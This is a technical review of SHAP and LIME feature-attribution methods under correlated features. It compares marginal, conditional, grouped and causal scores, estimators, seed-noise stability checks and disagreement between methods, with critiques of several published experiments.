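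"True to the Model or True to the Data?" uses the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depends on 40 of them. It then fits a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP also gave credit to genes the Lasso had ignored. But marginal SHAP did about as well when the Lasso was replaced with an elastic net, a similar model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas the preparatory calculation for conditional SHAP took six hours. So even when the question is about the data, changing the model may be easier than switching from marginal to conditional SHAP.

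Frye and colleagues show that if a classifier's probabilities are perfectly accurate, the conditional value of a coalition is the true probability of the outcome given the known features. Conditional SHAP scores then depend only on the data, so every perfect classifier gets the same ones. In a test on survey data about drug use, they trained a separate model for each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features and measured how much each feature improved accuracy. The results matched the averaged conditional scores of a single model trained on all ten.

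The model-or-data distinction helps with the hardest practical case, a sensitive feature such as sex. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The retrained network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its average marginal score for sex was zero, but the two networks had similar conditional SHAP scores. Frye and colleagues regard the zero as misleading because it hides a bias that remains in the predictions. Sundararajan and Najmi object instead to a nonzero score in this situation, because an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model uses the feature.

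Whether the marginal or the conditional score is the right one depends on the rule the auditor is enforcing. If the rule forbids using sex as an input, the marginal score is relevant, although checking the model's list of inputs is quicker. If the rule concerns how predictions differ between men and women, a marginal score of zero doesn't show that the model complies. A nonzero conditional score doesn't prove a violation either. It can arise because the model has reconstructed sex from other columns, or because it uses something like working hours, which differ between men and women. Comparing the predictions for men and women directly is a better starting point.

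*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, which scores a feature's total effect on the prediction, including its effect through other features in the real world. In the earlier example, where f = x₁ and the correlation is 0.9, the scores depend on which feature causes the other. If x₂ causes x₁, changing x₂ would change x₁ and therefore the prediction, so the scores are 0.55 and 0.45, as in conditional SHAP. If x₁ causes x₂, changing x₂ would not affect the prediction, so the scores are 1 and 0, as in marginal SHAP. The data look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know the direction of causation from another source.

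The dispute is still open in 2026. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and omits the marginal one, even though the most widely used software mostly computes marginal scores. For a reviewer who wants to know how a model responds to its inputs, marginal SHAP seems the better default, provided someone has checked how the model behaves on inputs unlike those in the data. Conditional SHAP suits questions about what the features reveal, if the analyst can estimate the conditional distributions well. If a report mentions only "SHAP values", readers can't tell whether the scores are marginal or conditional.

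### An experiment by Bank of England staff

In *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino tested how well common methods rank features when the features are correlated. They generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with correlated ones. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a neural network to each dataset, and ranked the features with SHAP, LIME and two global methods. They compared these rankings with the order of the weights used to generate the data, focusing on the top ten features, and repeated the procedure 500 times.

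Every method recovered the true order almost perfectly when the features were independent. With correlated features, the median rank agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In some runs it was negative. Features among the three most important often dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight moved up.

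Cickovic and Serafino conclude that attribution methods become unreliable under realistic conditions and can hide what drives a model's behaviour. Their experiment doesn't establish that the methods hide what drives the model, because it compares the feature rankings with the weights that generated the data, not with what the fitted model uses. The fitted model may rely on different features from the ones that generated the outcome, or the explanation method may misreport what the fitted model does, and the rank agreement combines both errors.

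Suppose the outcome depends only on x₁, but a random forest splits about equally often on x₁ and its near-duplicate x₂. Its predictions would then resemble the average of the two, and marginal SHAP would give each feature half the credit. Those scores would describe the forest correctly, but they would count as an error by SHAP in the experiment. They would still mislead someone who wants to know what generated the outcome, so the low agreement is a fair warning for that purpose, but it doesn't show that SHAP described the forest wrongly.

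The linear regression could have separated the two errors. Its marginal SHAP score for each feature is the fitted coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. If all the features have the same spread, averaging the absolute scores over many rows therefore ranks the features by the absolute size of their fitted coefficients. Any disagreement with the true weights would then come from the fit. The post doesn't compare the rankings with the fitted coefficients or report how accurate the models were.

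The correlations were also stronger than they sound. Cickovic and Serafino describe them as modest, with a median absolute value of about 0.20 across the 1,225 pairs of features, but a smaller number of pairs had stronger correlations. The other 49 features may also jointly predict a feature well even if none of them does so alone. Weak correlations between pairs of columns therefore don't guarantee that marginal and conditional scores will be close. A better check is to predict each column from all the others and see how much of its variation they explain.

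## Methods for explaining models with correlated features

A reviewer can check in an afternoon whether correlation is likely to have distorted a set of scores. Correcting the distortion takes more work. Group scores require deciding which features to group, conditional SHAP requires estimating how the features vary together, and causal versions require facts that the data don't contain.

### Checking for the problem

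The quickest check is a table of pairwise correlations. Aas and colleagues use Kendall's τ to catch more than linear relationships. It measures how consistently two features put rows in the same order. They convert it to a distance, 1 − |τ|, and cluster the features that are close to each other. In their mortgage data, 28 features fell into 12 groups. They cluster once for the whole dataset because separate clusters for each customer would make explanations hard to compare.

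The reviewer can also check whether the altered copies are realistic by saving the ones that the explainer feeds to the model and training a classifier to tell them from real rows. If the classifier does no better than chance on fresh examples, the copies are probably realistic. A simpler test for two normally distributed features is to count the copies where the gap between the features is more than three times its standard deviation in real data. About 0.3% of real rows have such a gap. If the explainer draws the two features separately, the share is 3% at a correlation of 0.5 and 34% at 0.9.

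*A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) found with a formal test that LIME's copies differed significantly from the training data. With thousands of copies, though, such a test can detect differences too small to matter, so it also helps to check what the model predicts for the least plausible copies. Predictions far outside the range for real rows are a clear warning.

### Scoring correlated features as a group

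Take again a bank that refits its model every month and uses a customer's balance on the first and second day of the month as two of the features. For a customer one standard deviation above average on both, marginal SHAP gives these scores (invented, in percentage points):

| Model | Balance on day 1 | Balance on day 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | +7.1 | +1.0 | +8.1 |
| February | +2.4 | +5.5 | +7.9 |
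| March | +9.6 | −1.5 | +8.1 |
| April | +4.2 | +3.8 | +8.0 |

The balances rarely differ, so the data determine their combined effect but provide little information about how to divide it. The individual scores vary by about 7 points and one changes sign, while their sum varies by 0.2. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) explains why comparing two such features is especially unreliable. If their total is fixed, one score can rise only when the other falls, so the difference between them has twice the variance it would have if they varied independently. In a group of m features, the factor is m/(m − 1). *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) found that relying on a single boosted ensemble didn't remove the instability that correlated features cause in SHAP scores, and that a very large ensemble made it worse.

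The simplest remedy is to add up the scores in each group. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) instead treat each group as a single player in *groupShapley*, so its members are always present or absent together. They prove that the two approaches agree if the groups are independent and the model adds up a separate effect for each. Otherwise they can differ. For example, the fraud model adds 12 points only when three conditions all hold. SHAP gives each condition 4 points, so the first two sum to 8. If those two form one player, neither that player nor the third condition can add anything without the other, so each gets 6. The third condition's score rises from 4 to 6 only because the other two are grouped. A report should therefore state the grouping, and Jullum and colleagues suggest that trying several groupings can be informative.

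Scoring features in groups can also remove the need to choose between marginal and conditional SHAP. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) notes that the two give the same group scores when the groups are independent of one another, because the present groups then carry no information about the absent ones.

This depends on how the analyst forms the groups. In a car-insurance example, Jullum and colleagues sorted 23 features by meaning into personal information, track record and car information. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the predicted risk of a claim and track record raised it. These groups are easy to understand, but a driver's age and job may well be related to their record, so some of the correlation problem remains. Clustering features by correlation addresses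 the problem more directly. In simulations with ten features, each group's score stayed close to the sum of its features' individual scores, even when features within a group had a correlation of 0.87, as long as the correlation between groups was low.

Grouping also saves a great deal of computation. Fifty features form about a thousand trillion coalitions, while five groups form 32.

Grouping loses detail. The +8.1 for March doesn't show that a higher balance on day 2 lowers the prediction, and an engineer can't tell from it which data feed the model relies on. The group score also isn't stable for every customer. For someone with a high balance on day 1 and an average one on day 2, it would range from 2.4 to 9.6. That customer's prediction would vary just as much, so the explanation correctly reflects instability in the models.

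Owen values recover some of the detail by dividing credit between the groups first and then within each group. In the fraud example, they give the grouped conditions 3 points each and the third condition 6. However, they would bring back the arbitrary split between the two balances that grouping was meant to avoid.

### Estimating conditional SHAP

Since exact matches for the instance's known values are rare, conditional SHAP has to estimate its coalition values. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compare several ways to do this:

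- Gaussian: assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution and use its formula to draw the absent features.
- Gaussian copula: convert each feature to a normal scale by rank, apply the Gaussian method, and convert the draws back.
- Empirical: use training rows, with more weight on those that are close to the instance on the known features.
- Tree-based: for each coalition, fit a tree that predicts the absent features from the present ones, and draw from the training rows in the instance's leaf.
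- Generative: train one neural network, here a model named VAEAC, to fill in any set of missing features.
- Regression: skip the draws and train a model to predict f(x) from the known features alone, usually with a separate model for each coalition.

In Aas and colleagues' test with ten skewed features, the average error was 0.307 for the empirical method, 0.377 for the Gaussian and 0.526 for the copula, all less than half of KernelSHAP's. The copula method had a larger error than the Gaussian even though the copula is designed for skewed data. The best method was a combination that used the empirical method when up to three features were known and the Gaussian otherwise, because few rows match on many features at once.

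The true scores are unknown for real data, so Olsen and colleagues measured the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the estimated value of each coalition. A smaller gap is better, but even a perfect estimator would leave a gap of unknown size. The figures are therefore useful for ranking methods but not for judging how close any of them is to the truth. The last row comes from *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, which repeated the test with TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on over 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN can handle each coalition without retraining.

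| | Abalone | Diabetes | Wine | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 7 | 10 | 11 | 14 |
| Mean absolute correlation | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Assuming independence | 8.68 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian | 1.35 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.22 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Tree-based | 1.39 | 0.158 | 0.102 | – |
| Generative (VAEAC) | 1.18 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
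| Best regression per coalition | 1.17 | 0.126 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
| TabPFN per coalition, best version | 1.14 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

The mean correlation of 0.06 in the census column is misleading because it covers only the numerical features. Most of the census features are categories, including marital status and family relationship, which are clearly related. Independence is therefore a less safe assumption than the mean suggests, and the better estimators reduced the gap by a third.

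A badly chosen estimator can be worse than assuming that features are independent. On the wine data, a method that assumed the wrong distribution had a gap of 0.202, compared with 0.145 for the independence method. On the census data, one neural network had a gap of 0.085, about twice that of the independence method. Olsen and colleagues recommend a parametric method such as the Gaussian if its assumptions nearly hold, and otherwise a generative method or a regression of the same type as the model being explained. For example, the wine model was a random forest, and random forests estimated its coalition values best. They consider the independence method sufficient when features have almost no dependence, and it also did relatively better with only 100 training rows.

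Corr-SHAP, by Hamdi and colleagues, is a faster method. It fits a normal distribution, pulling the estimated correlations towards zero to make them steadier in small samples. It samples fewer coalitions made up of highly correlated features, then reweights the results to correct for this. By default, it fills in each absent feature with its expected value instead of averaging over many draws, which can give wrong results for models with thresholds. Suppose a model adds 40 points of risk for incomes below €20,000, and the known features imply an average income of €25,000 and a 30% chance that the income is below €20,000. The correct average effect is 12 points, but filling in €25,000 gives zero, and sampling more coalitions doesn't fix the error.

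The evidence for Corr-SHAP is thin. Hamdi and colleagues tested it on XGBoost models for two medical and two synthetic datasets, but did not compare it with the estimators above. They conclude that its scores are more faithful and more stable, but their result tables contain only median ratios between methods. The ratio is 1.00 relative to KernelSHAP on all four datasets and 0.54 to 0.89 relative to Leverage SHAP. KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP estimate the same quantity, so the mismatch suggests that the methods ran with different settings. In one synthetic dataset, the outcome depends only on x₁, which has three near-copies. Corr-SHAP spread the credit over all four features, while Leverage SHAP gave nearly all of it to x₁. Hamdi and colleagues count this against Leverage SHAP, but it is the correct marginal answer for a model that relies mostly on x₁.

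### Adding causal knowledge

Causal Shapley values count a feature's effect through other features as well as its direct effect. Asymmetric Shapley values use the same coalition values as conditional SHAP but average only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects.

Suppose a credit score adds 10 points per standard deviation of income and 5 per standard deviation of education, and the two have a correlation of 0.6. If an applicant is one standard deviation above average in both, their credit score is 15 points above the mean.

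| Method | Education | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 5 | 10 |
| Conditional SHAP | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Causal, education affects income | 8 | 7 |
| Causal, income affects education | 3.5 | 11.5 |
| Asymmetric, education first | 11 | 4 |
| Asymmetric, income first | 2 | 13 |

In the third row, raising education adds 5 points directly and 10 × 0.6 = 6 through income. Education adds 11 points if it comes first and 5 if income is already set, for an average of 8. Raising income doesn't change education, so income adds 10 points if it comes first. If it comes second, it adds only 4, because education has already added the other 6. If a third factor, such as family background, explained the whole correlation, the causal scores would equal the marginal ones.

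Asymmetric Shapley values need only a causal ordering of the features, which can be partial, but they give all shared credit to the earliest cause. Causal Shapley values also require knowing whether features at the same stage influence each other or share a hidden cause. Since the data can't establish the causal direction, an analyst who is unsure of it should report the scores under each plausible direction. In this example, the ranking depends on which direction is assumed. Causal scores are worth the extra work when the question includes influence through other features, such as how much education affects the model's score when its effect on income is included.

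### Versions of LIME that respect correlation

LIME normally replaces each feature's value in a table separately (*Which LIME should I trust?*, 2025). *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* suggests using real training rows near the instance instead. An analyst could also draw values for the absent features with one of the conditional estimators.

Either change makes the copies more realistic, but it also gives the surrogate model correlated columns, whose separate effects are harder to estimate. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard errors of the coefficients are about seven times as large as with independent columns. The ridge penalty, which hardly matters with 5,000 independent copies, can also change the scores. Suppose f = x₁ and x₂ is a near-duplicate of x₁. With 100 equally weighted neighbours and standardised features, a penalty of 1 gives x₁ a score of 0.75 and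 x₂ a score of 0.25, so LIME no longer gives zero to a feature that the model ignores.

*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) keeps LIME's usual copies but rates how typical each is and multiplies the model's predicted probability by that rating. This seems to be a mistake. If a model returns 80% for every input, an implausible copy with a rating of 0.5 enters the regression as 40%. The surrogate then gives positive scores to features whose replacement makes a copy look odd, even though the model ignores every feature. Using the rating as a regression weight would avoid this, because every copy would still have an output of 80%.

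### Cost and fragility

Cickovic and Serafino argue that conditional and causal SHAP are impractical for routine use because they take too much computation and are too fragile with many features. They would prefer to explain groups of features, although they concede that defining the groups can become a research task in itself.

The most accurate method in the census test trained a separate model for each of 16,382 coalitions and took 35 days of processor time, compared with 70 minutes for the method that assumes features are independent. But conditional SHAP isn't always slower. When Olsen and colleagues explained 250 predictions of a model with eight features, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes and the independence method 36, because both spent nearly all their time running the model. One regression method took under two minutes, almost all of it for training that an analyst does only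 once.

With a single pass per coalition, TabPFN cut the census calculation to about 11 hours, with a gap of 0.029 instead of 0.026. It ran on a graphics processor, so the times aren't strictly comparable. Its most striking saving was on the full abalone data, where it took 4 minutes and VAEAC took 12 hours. A simpler regression took under 4 minutes on the same data, with a gap only about 4% larger.

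Software is less of an obstacle than it was. *shapr* (2025) describes an R package, with a Python version, that estimates conditional SHAP in parallel and detects when the scores have converged. Putting the census features into five groups would also cut the number of models needed from 16,382 to 30 and, at the same average speed, the running time from 35 days to about an hour and a half.

A conditional estimator can do worse than one that assumes independent features, as happened on the wine and census data, and an analyst has to run the comparison to find out. The real datasets in these comparisons have at most 14 features, whereas Cickovic and Serafino's simulated data had 50. With 50 features, group scores are safer unless someone has tested the conditional estimator on that data.

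## Measuring how far scores move between runs, settings and methods

A single table of SHAP or LIME scores doesn't show how much the scores would change with another random seed, kernel width or set of background rows. An analyst can find out by repeating the explanation, changing one thing at a time, and measuring how well the results agree.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose an analyst has two explanations of the same applicant's prediction. The scores are invented, in percentage points, and are ranked by absolute size. The last column gives each score as a percentage of the sum of absolute scores, which is 25 in both explanations.

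| Feature | Score A | Rank A | Score B | Rank B | Share of total, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +10 | 1 | +8 | 2 | +40% to +32% |
| Debts | +6 | 2 | +9 | 1 | +24% to +36% |
| Years as a customer | −5 | 3 | −1 | 5 | −20% to −4% |
| Income | +3 | 4 | −4 | 3 | +12% to −16% |
| Age | +1 | 5 | +3 | 4 | +4% to +12% |

Four measures cover most needs:

- Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-ranked features that both explanations share. The top three share missed payments and debts, so the overlap is 2/3.
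- Sign agreement is the fraction of features with the same sign, here 4/5.
- Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Spearman's version uses the rank differences d: 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Kendall's τ counts pairs of features. Seven pairs are in the same order and three are reversed, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Reports should name the version they use.
- Change as a share of the total is 28 percentage points for income, the largest in the table.

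Two random rankings of n features share k/n of their top k on average. That is 60% here, so a top-k overlap of 67% is hardly better than chance. Rank correlation ignores the signs of the scores when features are ranked by absolute size. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of two explanations with a rank correlation of 1.00 and an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of −0.83. A comparison therefore needs at least one measure of order, one of sign and one of size.

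The sizes of SHAP and LIME scores should be compared as shares of the total, because the raw scores differ in units or meaning. In Patel's study of the two methods, rerunning the explainer moved the raw score for age 6.8 times as much with LIME as with SHAP, but that ratio compares a slope with a change in probability. As a share of the total, LIME's score moved 5.1 times as much. However, a feature's share falls when another feature's score doubles, even if its own score hasn't changed, so raw scores are better for comparing results from the same method.

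### Seed noise comes first

Seed noise is the movement in scores when the same explainer is rerun on the same instance with another seed. Someone comparing two printouts can't tell a smaller change from an accident of sampling, so the analyst should measure seed noise before anything else:

1. Choose a sample of instances, perhaps 50 to 100, and explain each with at least five seeds. Five runs give ten pairs to compare. The median difference is the typical noise, and Patel uses the 95th percentile as the threshold for a large change.
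2. Change one setting at a time and compare the movement with the noise.
3. Compare SHAP with LIME last, using the same model output, instances and encoding.

| Setting | Change to try | Likely meaning of a movement well above the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Sample count | Four times as many coalitions or copies | The original count was too small |
| Kernel width (LIME) | Half and double | The feature's effect differs between neighbourhoods |
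| Bins (LIME) | Ten bins, or none | The score depends on the bin edges; without bins it becomes a slope |
| Background rows (SHAP) | A new sample, then a larger one | There were too few rows, or the comparison group has changed |
| Encoding | Exact ages instead of age bands | The score describes the recoded feature |

Keeping the same seed when changing a setting, where possible, makes small effects visible because the two explanations share most of their random draws. But a real effect can still be smaller than the variation between seeds, and a reader with one printout from each setting would not notice it.

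The seeds have to control every random step, including the choice of background rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that its seed did not control which coalitions KernelSHAP sampled. The analyst should treat each instance as one observation. Ten pairs made from five runs of one applicant share runs, so they provide much less information than pairs from ten applicants.

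### What reruns show

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) tested how far down a ranking a reader can trust the order. They ran SHAP and LIME 50 times on each of 50 instances from four datasets and estimated the distribution of each feature's scores across the runs. They then measured the separation between two features' distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A ranking is "k-stable" if its top k features are separated by at least a chosen amount.

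If two features' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ and their means differ by Δ, the separation is

(2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / 2σ

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of one standard deviation gives 0.55, two give 0.81 and four give 0.98. An analyst who has only a handful of reruns can apply the same idea by checking whether the gap between neighbouring features is several times their seed noise.

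For a random forest, SHAP's ranking was stable at least as far down the list as LIME's for every instance in two of the datasets, and for 96% and 74% of instances in the other two. SHAP's scores were practically identical across runs in the first two datasets. That is possible only if the background data stay the same, so these results don't show how much the scores vary when the background data change.

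Hwang and colleagues drew a new set of 100 background rows for each of five runs. In one experiment, they used KernelSHAP to explain a neural network's predictions for borrowers in a credit dataset with ten features. The top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs on the same borrower. Their budget of 1,024 coalitions covers every possible coalition of ten features, so the differences probably came from the change in background rows. The top feature was much more stable on two smaller datasets, where the usual one kept its place in about 96% to 97% of runs.

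The straight-line distance between the two lists of scores, a common measure of the size of a change, did not reveal this. It almost never exceeded the reference level that Hwang and colleagues had calculated from randomly generated scores. The likely reason is that several features had similar scores, so small changes could reorder them. Reordering matters little to an engineer who sees scores of 5.0 and 4.9, but a lender that tells the applicant only the "main reason" may give a different reason after each run.

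Summarising the background data with K-means clustering greatly reduced seed noise but moved the scores away from those for the full background data. For a decision tree on the same credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-background result by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when the background was 100 random rows. Scores with low seed noise can therefore still be far from the ones the analyst wanted.

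A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. Hwang and colleagues found that uncertain predictions usually had noisier explanations, but on the credit dataset, several models had noisier explanations for their more confident predictions. They also found that on small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the scores more than redrawing the background rows did. On large datasets, redrawing the rows changed them more.

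### Error bars

The simplest error bar is the standard deviation of a score over several seeds. That estimate is uncertain by about 35% with five runs and about 24% with ten. Averaging the runs gives a better score than any single run if the estimator isn't biased.

KernelSHAP's bias seems negligible. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) explained the same census prediction 250 times and found that almost all the error was variance. They also derived a provably unbiased version of KernelSHAP, but it had much higher variance, so they recommend the original. The variance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of sampled coalitions. Their method estimates the uncertainty while the explainer runs, so the explainer can stop once the scores have converged.

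*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presents BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which calculate an interval for each score from a single run. Both methods estimate the uncertainty in the surrogate's coefficients from the size of its errors. To test the intervals, the researchers explained predictions with 100 altered copies and checked how often the 95% intervals contained the scores from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's intervals contained them 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the dataset. BayesSHAP's were less accurate, at 87.9% to 98.4%, and fell below 90% on both tabular datasets tested.

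The same calculation estimates how many more copies the analyst needs. After S copies, the number still required for a 95% interval of plus or minus W is about

4s² / (w̄ × (W / 1.96)²) − S

where s² is the surrogate's weighted mean squared error and w̄ is the average weight. Suppose that 200 copies give s² = 0.01 and w̄ = 0.5, and the analyst wants each score to within one percentage point. The formula gives about 2,900 more copies. To get within half a point, the total would have to be about 12,300. Slack and colleagues found that the requirement varied greatly between images of the same handwritten digit, from 200 copies to 5,000 at the loosest precision they tried, so one fixed sample count will be wasteful for some instances and too small for others.

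These intervals cover only sampling error. The "true" score in the test is what the same method would give with many more copies, under the same kernel and the same way of replacing features. An interval can therefore be narrow even when the kernel width is badly chosen or the background is unsuitable. For SHAP, intervals based on the surrogate's errors can also be too wide, a problem that repeated runs avoid. KernelSHAP's scores can be exact even if its line fits badly, but BayesSHAP would still count the poor fit as uncertainty.

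### One feature binned six ways

Patel's study is a good example of comparing a setting's effect with seed noise. It uses UCI Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, and a random forest that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000. Patel kept the trained model fixed and grouped people's ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people. The model then received the midpoint of each bin instead of the exact age. With three equal-width bins, for example, the model received an age of 29.2 for everyone under about 41.

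Both methods explained predictions for the same 120 people under all six schemes and with exact ages, and LIME ran without its own binning. The table shows the typical change in each method's age score divided by that method's seed noise.

| Bins for age | SHAP, change ÷ noise | LIME, change ÷ noise | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
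| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

SHAP's scores changed by more than their noise in all six conditions, and LIME's did in two. When the scores are expressed as shares of the total, LIME's change clearly exceeds its noise in only one condition. The ratio of change to noise can be far below 1 because the before-and-after comparisons used the same seed, while the noise was measured by comparing runs with different seeds.

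Binning hardly changed the rankings. The median Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after binning was at least 0.979 for both methods, and the median overlap of the top three features was 100%. Rerunning LIME with exact ages changed its ranking more than binning did, with a correlation of 0.944, compared with 0.997 for SHAP. A reader who looked only at the top three features would usually have seen no change from binning, but a quoted age score could have been off by about 5% of the total under the coarsest scheme.

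The usual checks on the model would not have revealed the change either. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model separates high earners from others, fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. But depending on the scheme, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in their SHAP score for age with no change in predicted class. LIME's surrogate fit also barely changed, with a median R squared of 0.543 to 0.545.

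Patel offers three accounts of why SHAP responded more and doesn't choose between them:

- SHAP scores must add up to the prediction minus the base value, so any change in the output has to appear in the scores. LIME's intercept can absorb it.
- With SHAP, binning changes both the person's age and the ages in the background data. LIME still draws exact ages and fits a straight line across the steps that the bins create, which smooths them out.
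- LIME's greater seed noise may hide an effect of similar size.

Noise looks like the weakest of the three explanations, because random noise tends to enlarge absolute changes and LIME's measured changes were smaller than SHAP's. The other two explanations fit a simple calculation. Suppose a model adds half a point per year of age, and ages are normally distributed with a mean of 39 and a standard deviation of 14. A 20-year-old has a SHAP score of −9.5 points for age. If ages are grouped into three bins of equal width, the model receives 29.2 instead of 20, and the score shrinks to about −5.6. LIME's slope falls only from 0.5 to about 0.4 points per year. In this example, SHAP's larger change correctly reflects the different age that the model receives, so it isn't a sign of unreliability.

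The comparison of seed noise favors SHAP because it ran the model far more often. Each SHAP explanation used 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows, or about 60,000 runs, against 5,000 for LIME. If noise falls with the square root of the number of runs, giving LIME twelve times as many copies would cut its noise by a factor of about 3.5 and shrink the fivefold gap to about 1.5. Patel also describes only one set of 40 background rows, and redrawing them would probably have raised SHAP's noise. The results cover one feature, one dataset and one model, so the ratios may differ in other cases. The whole experiment took 62 minutes on 12 processor cores, so a similar check is practical for most tables.

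### Comparing methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) is the standard early study of disagreement between methods. It reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used several methods on the same prediction. Of the 25, 21 (84%) had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees looked for differences in the top features, their order and their signs. All but one said the sizes of scores from different methods aren't directly comparable.

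The researchers built six measures from these answers. Two are the top-k overlap and Spearman's correlation. Three are stricter versions of overlap, which count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both. The sixth is the fraction of feature pairs that are in the same order in both explanations. They applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, using data on criminal defendants (COMPAS), German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

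Disagreement was common and tended to be worse with more features, and worse for neural networks than for logistic regression. The main comparison for the defendants is less informative than it looks because it used the top five of seven features, so any two lists must share at least three, and random lists share 71% of their features on average. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but much less on news articles. Seed noise may account for part of the disagreement on text, because both methods used only 500 altered copies for articles averaging about 44 words. Krishna and colleagues checked that the scores had converged, at least for tables, by measuring the distance between lists of scores. In Hwang and colleagues' experiments, this kind of measure failed to detect reordering.

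They then showed 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the options, and a gradient method called Gradient × Input only 7.0% of the time. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, two suggested settling them with a measure such as faithfulness.

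More recently, Pratama and Tseng (2026) compared the two methods on credit scoring in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. They combined five models into one that predicts default from 17 columns of data, then ranked the columns by average SHAP score and by average LIME score. The two top-ten lists shared eight columns. Random lists would share about six on average, and eight or more about 5% of the time, so this is moderate evidence that the methods agree about which columns matter.

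SHAP and LIME agreed less about the order. Kendall's τ for the eight shared columns was 0.43, meaning that the two methods put 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order. With so few columns, unrelated rankings would correlate this strongly about 18% of the time. The τ also leaves out the most striking disagreement, which was over whether the applicant owns their home outright. LIME ranked that column first and SHAP ranked it eleventh, so it wasn't among the shared eight.

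That gap could arise even if both methods are working correctly. Suppose one applicant in ten owns a home, and owning one lowers the risk by 10 points, whatever the other features are. Default LIME compares owners with non-owners, so every applicant gets a score of +10 or −10. SHAP compares each applicant with the average, so the nine non-owners get +1 and the owner gets −9, for an average size of 1.8, compared with 10 for LIME. LIME therefore ranks rare categories higher than SHAP does. It isn't clear how much of the audit's disagreement this explains, because Pratama and Tseng averaged SHAP over 100 applicants and LIME over 50, and report no reruns with other seeds.

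They also describe the sign of the SHAP score for income as close to a coin flip, because its more common sign appeared for only 53% of applicants. This split doesn't measure instability. If higher income always lowers risk, applicants with below-average incomes get positive scores and those with above-average incomes get negative ones, so a nearly even split is expected. Checking whether a sign is unstable requires rerunning the explainer on the same applicant.

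### The same method on different models

Scores can also change when the model changes. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) trained four kinds of model on health data from 1,500 people to identify who had had a heart attack. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked their features differently. Body mass index, for example, came third in one model, seventh in another and last of ten in the other two. For one person, LIME's score for alcohol consumption pointed towards a heart attack in two of the models and away from it in the other two.

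In a second example, with 22 features and 500 airline passengers, even the top feature differed between models. It was travel class in two models, in-flight wifi in the third and online boarding in the fourth. A ranking from one model is therefore weak evidence about heart attacks or passenger satisfaction. SHAP and LIME may still have described each model correctly, since equally accurate models can rely on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares SHAP scores only between models that make the same predictions, and attributes the remaining disagreement to the type of model.

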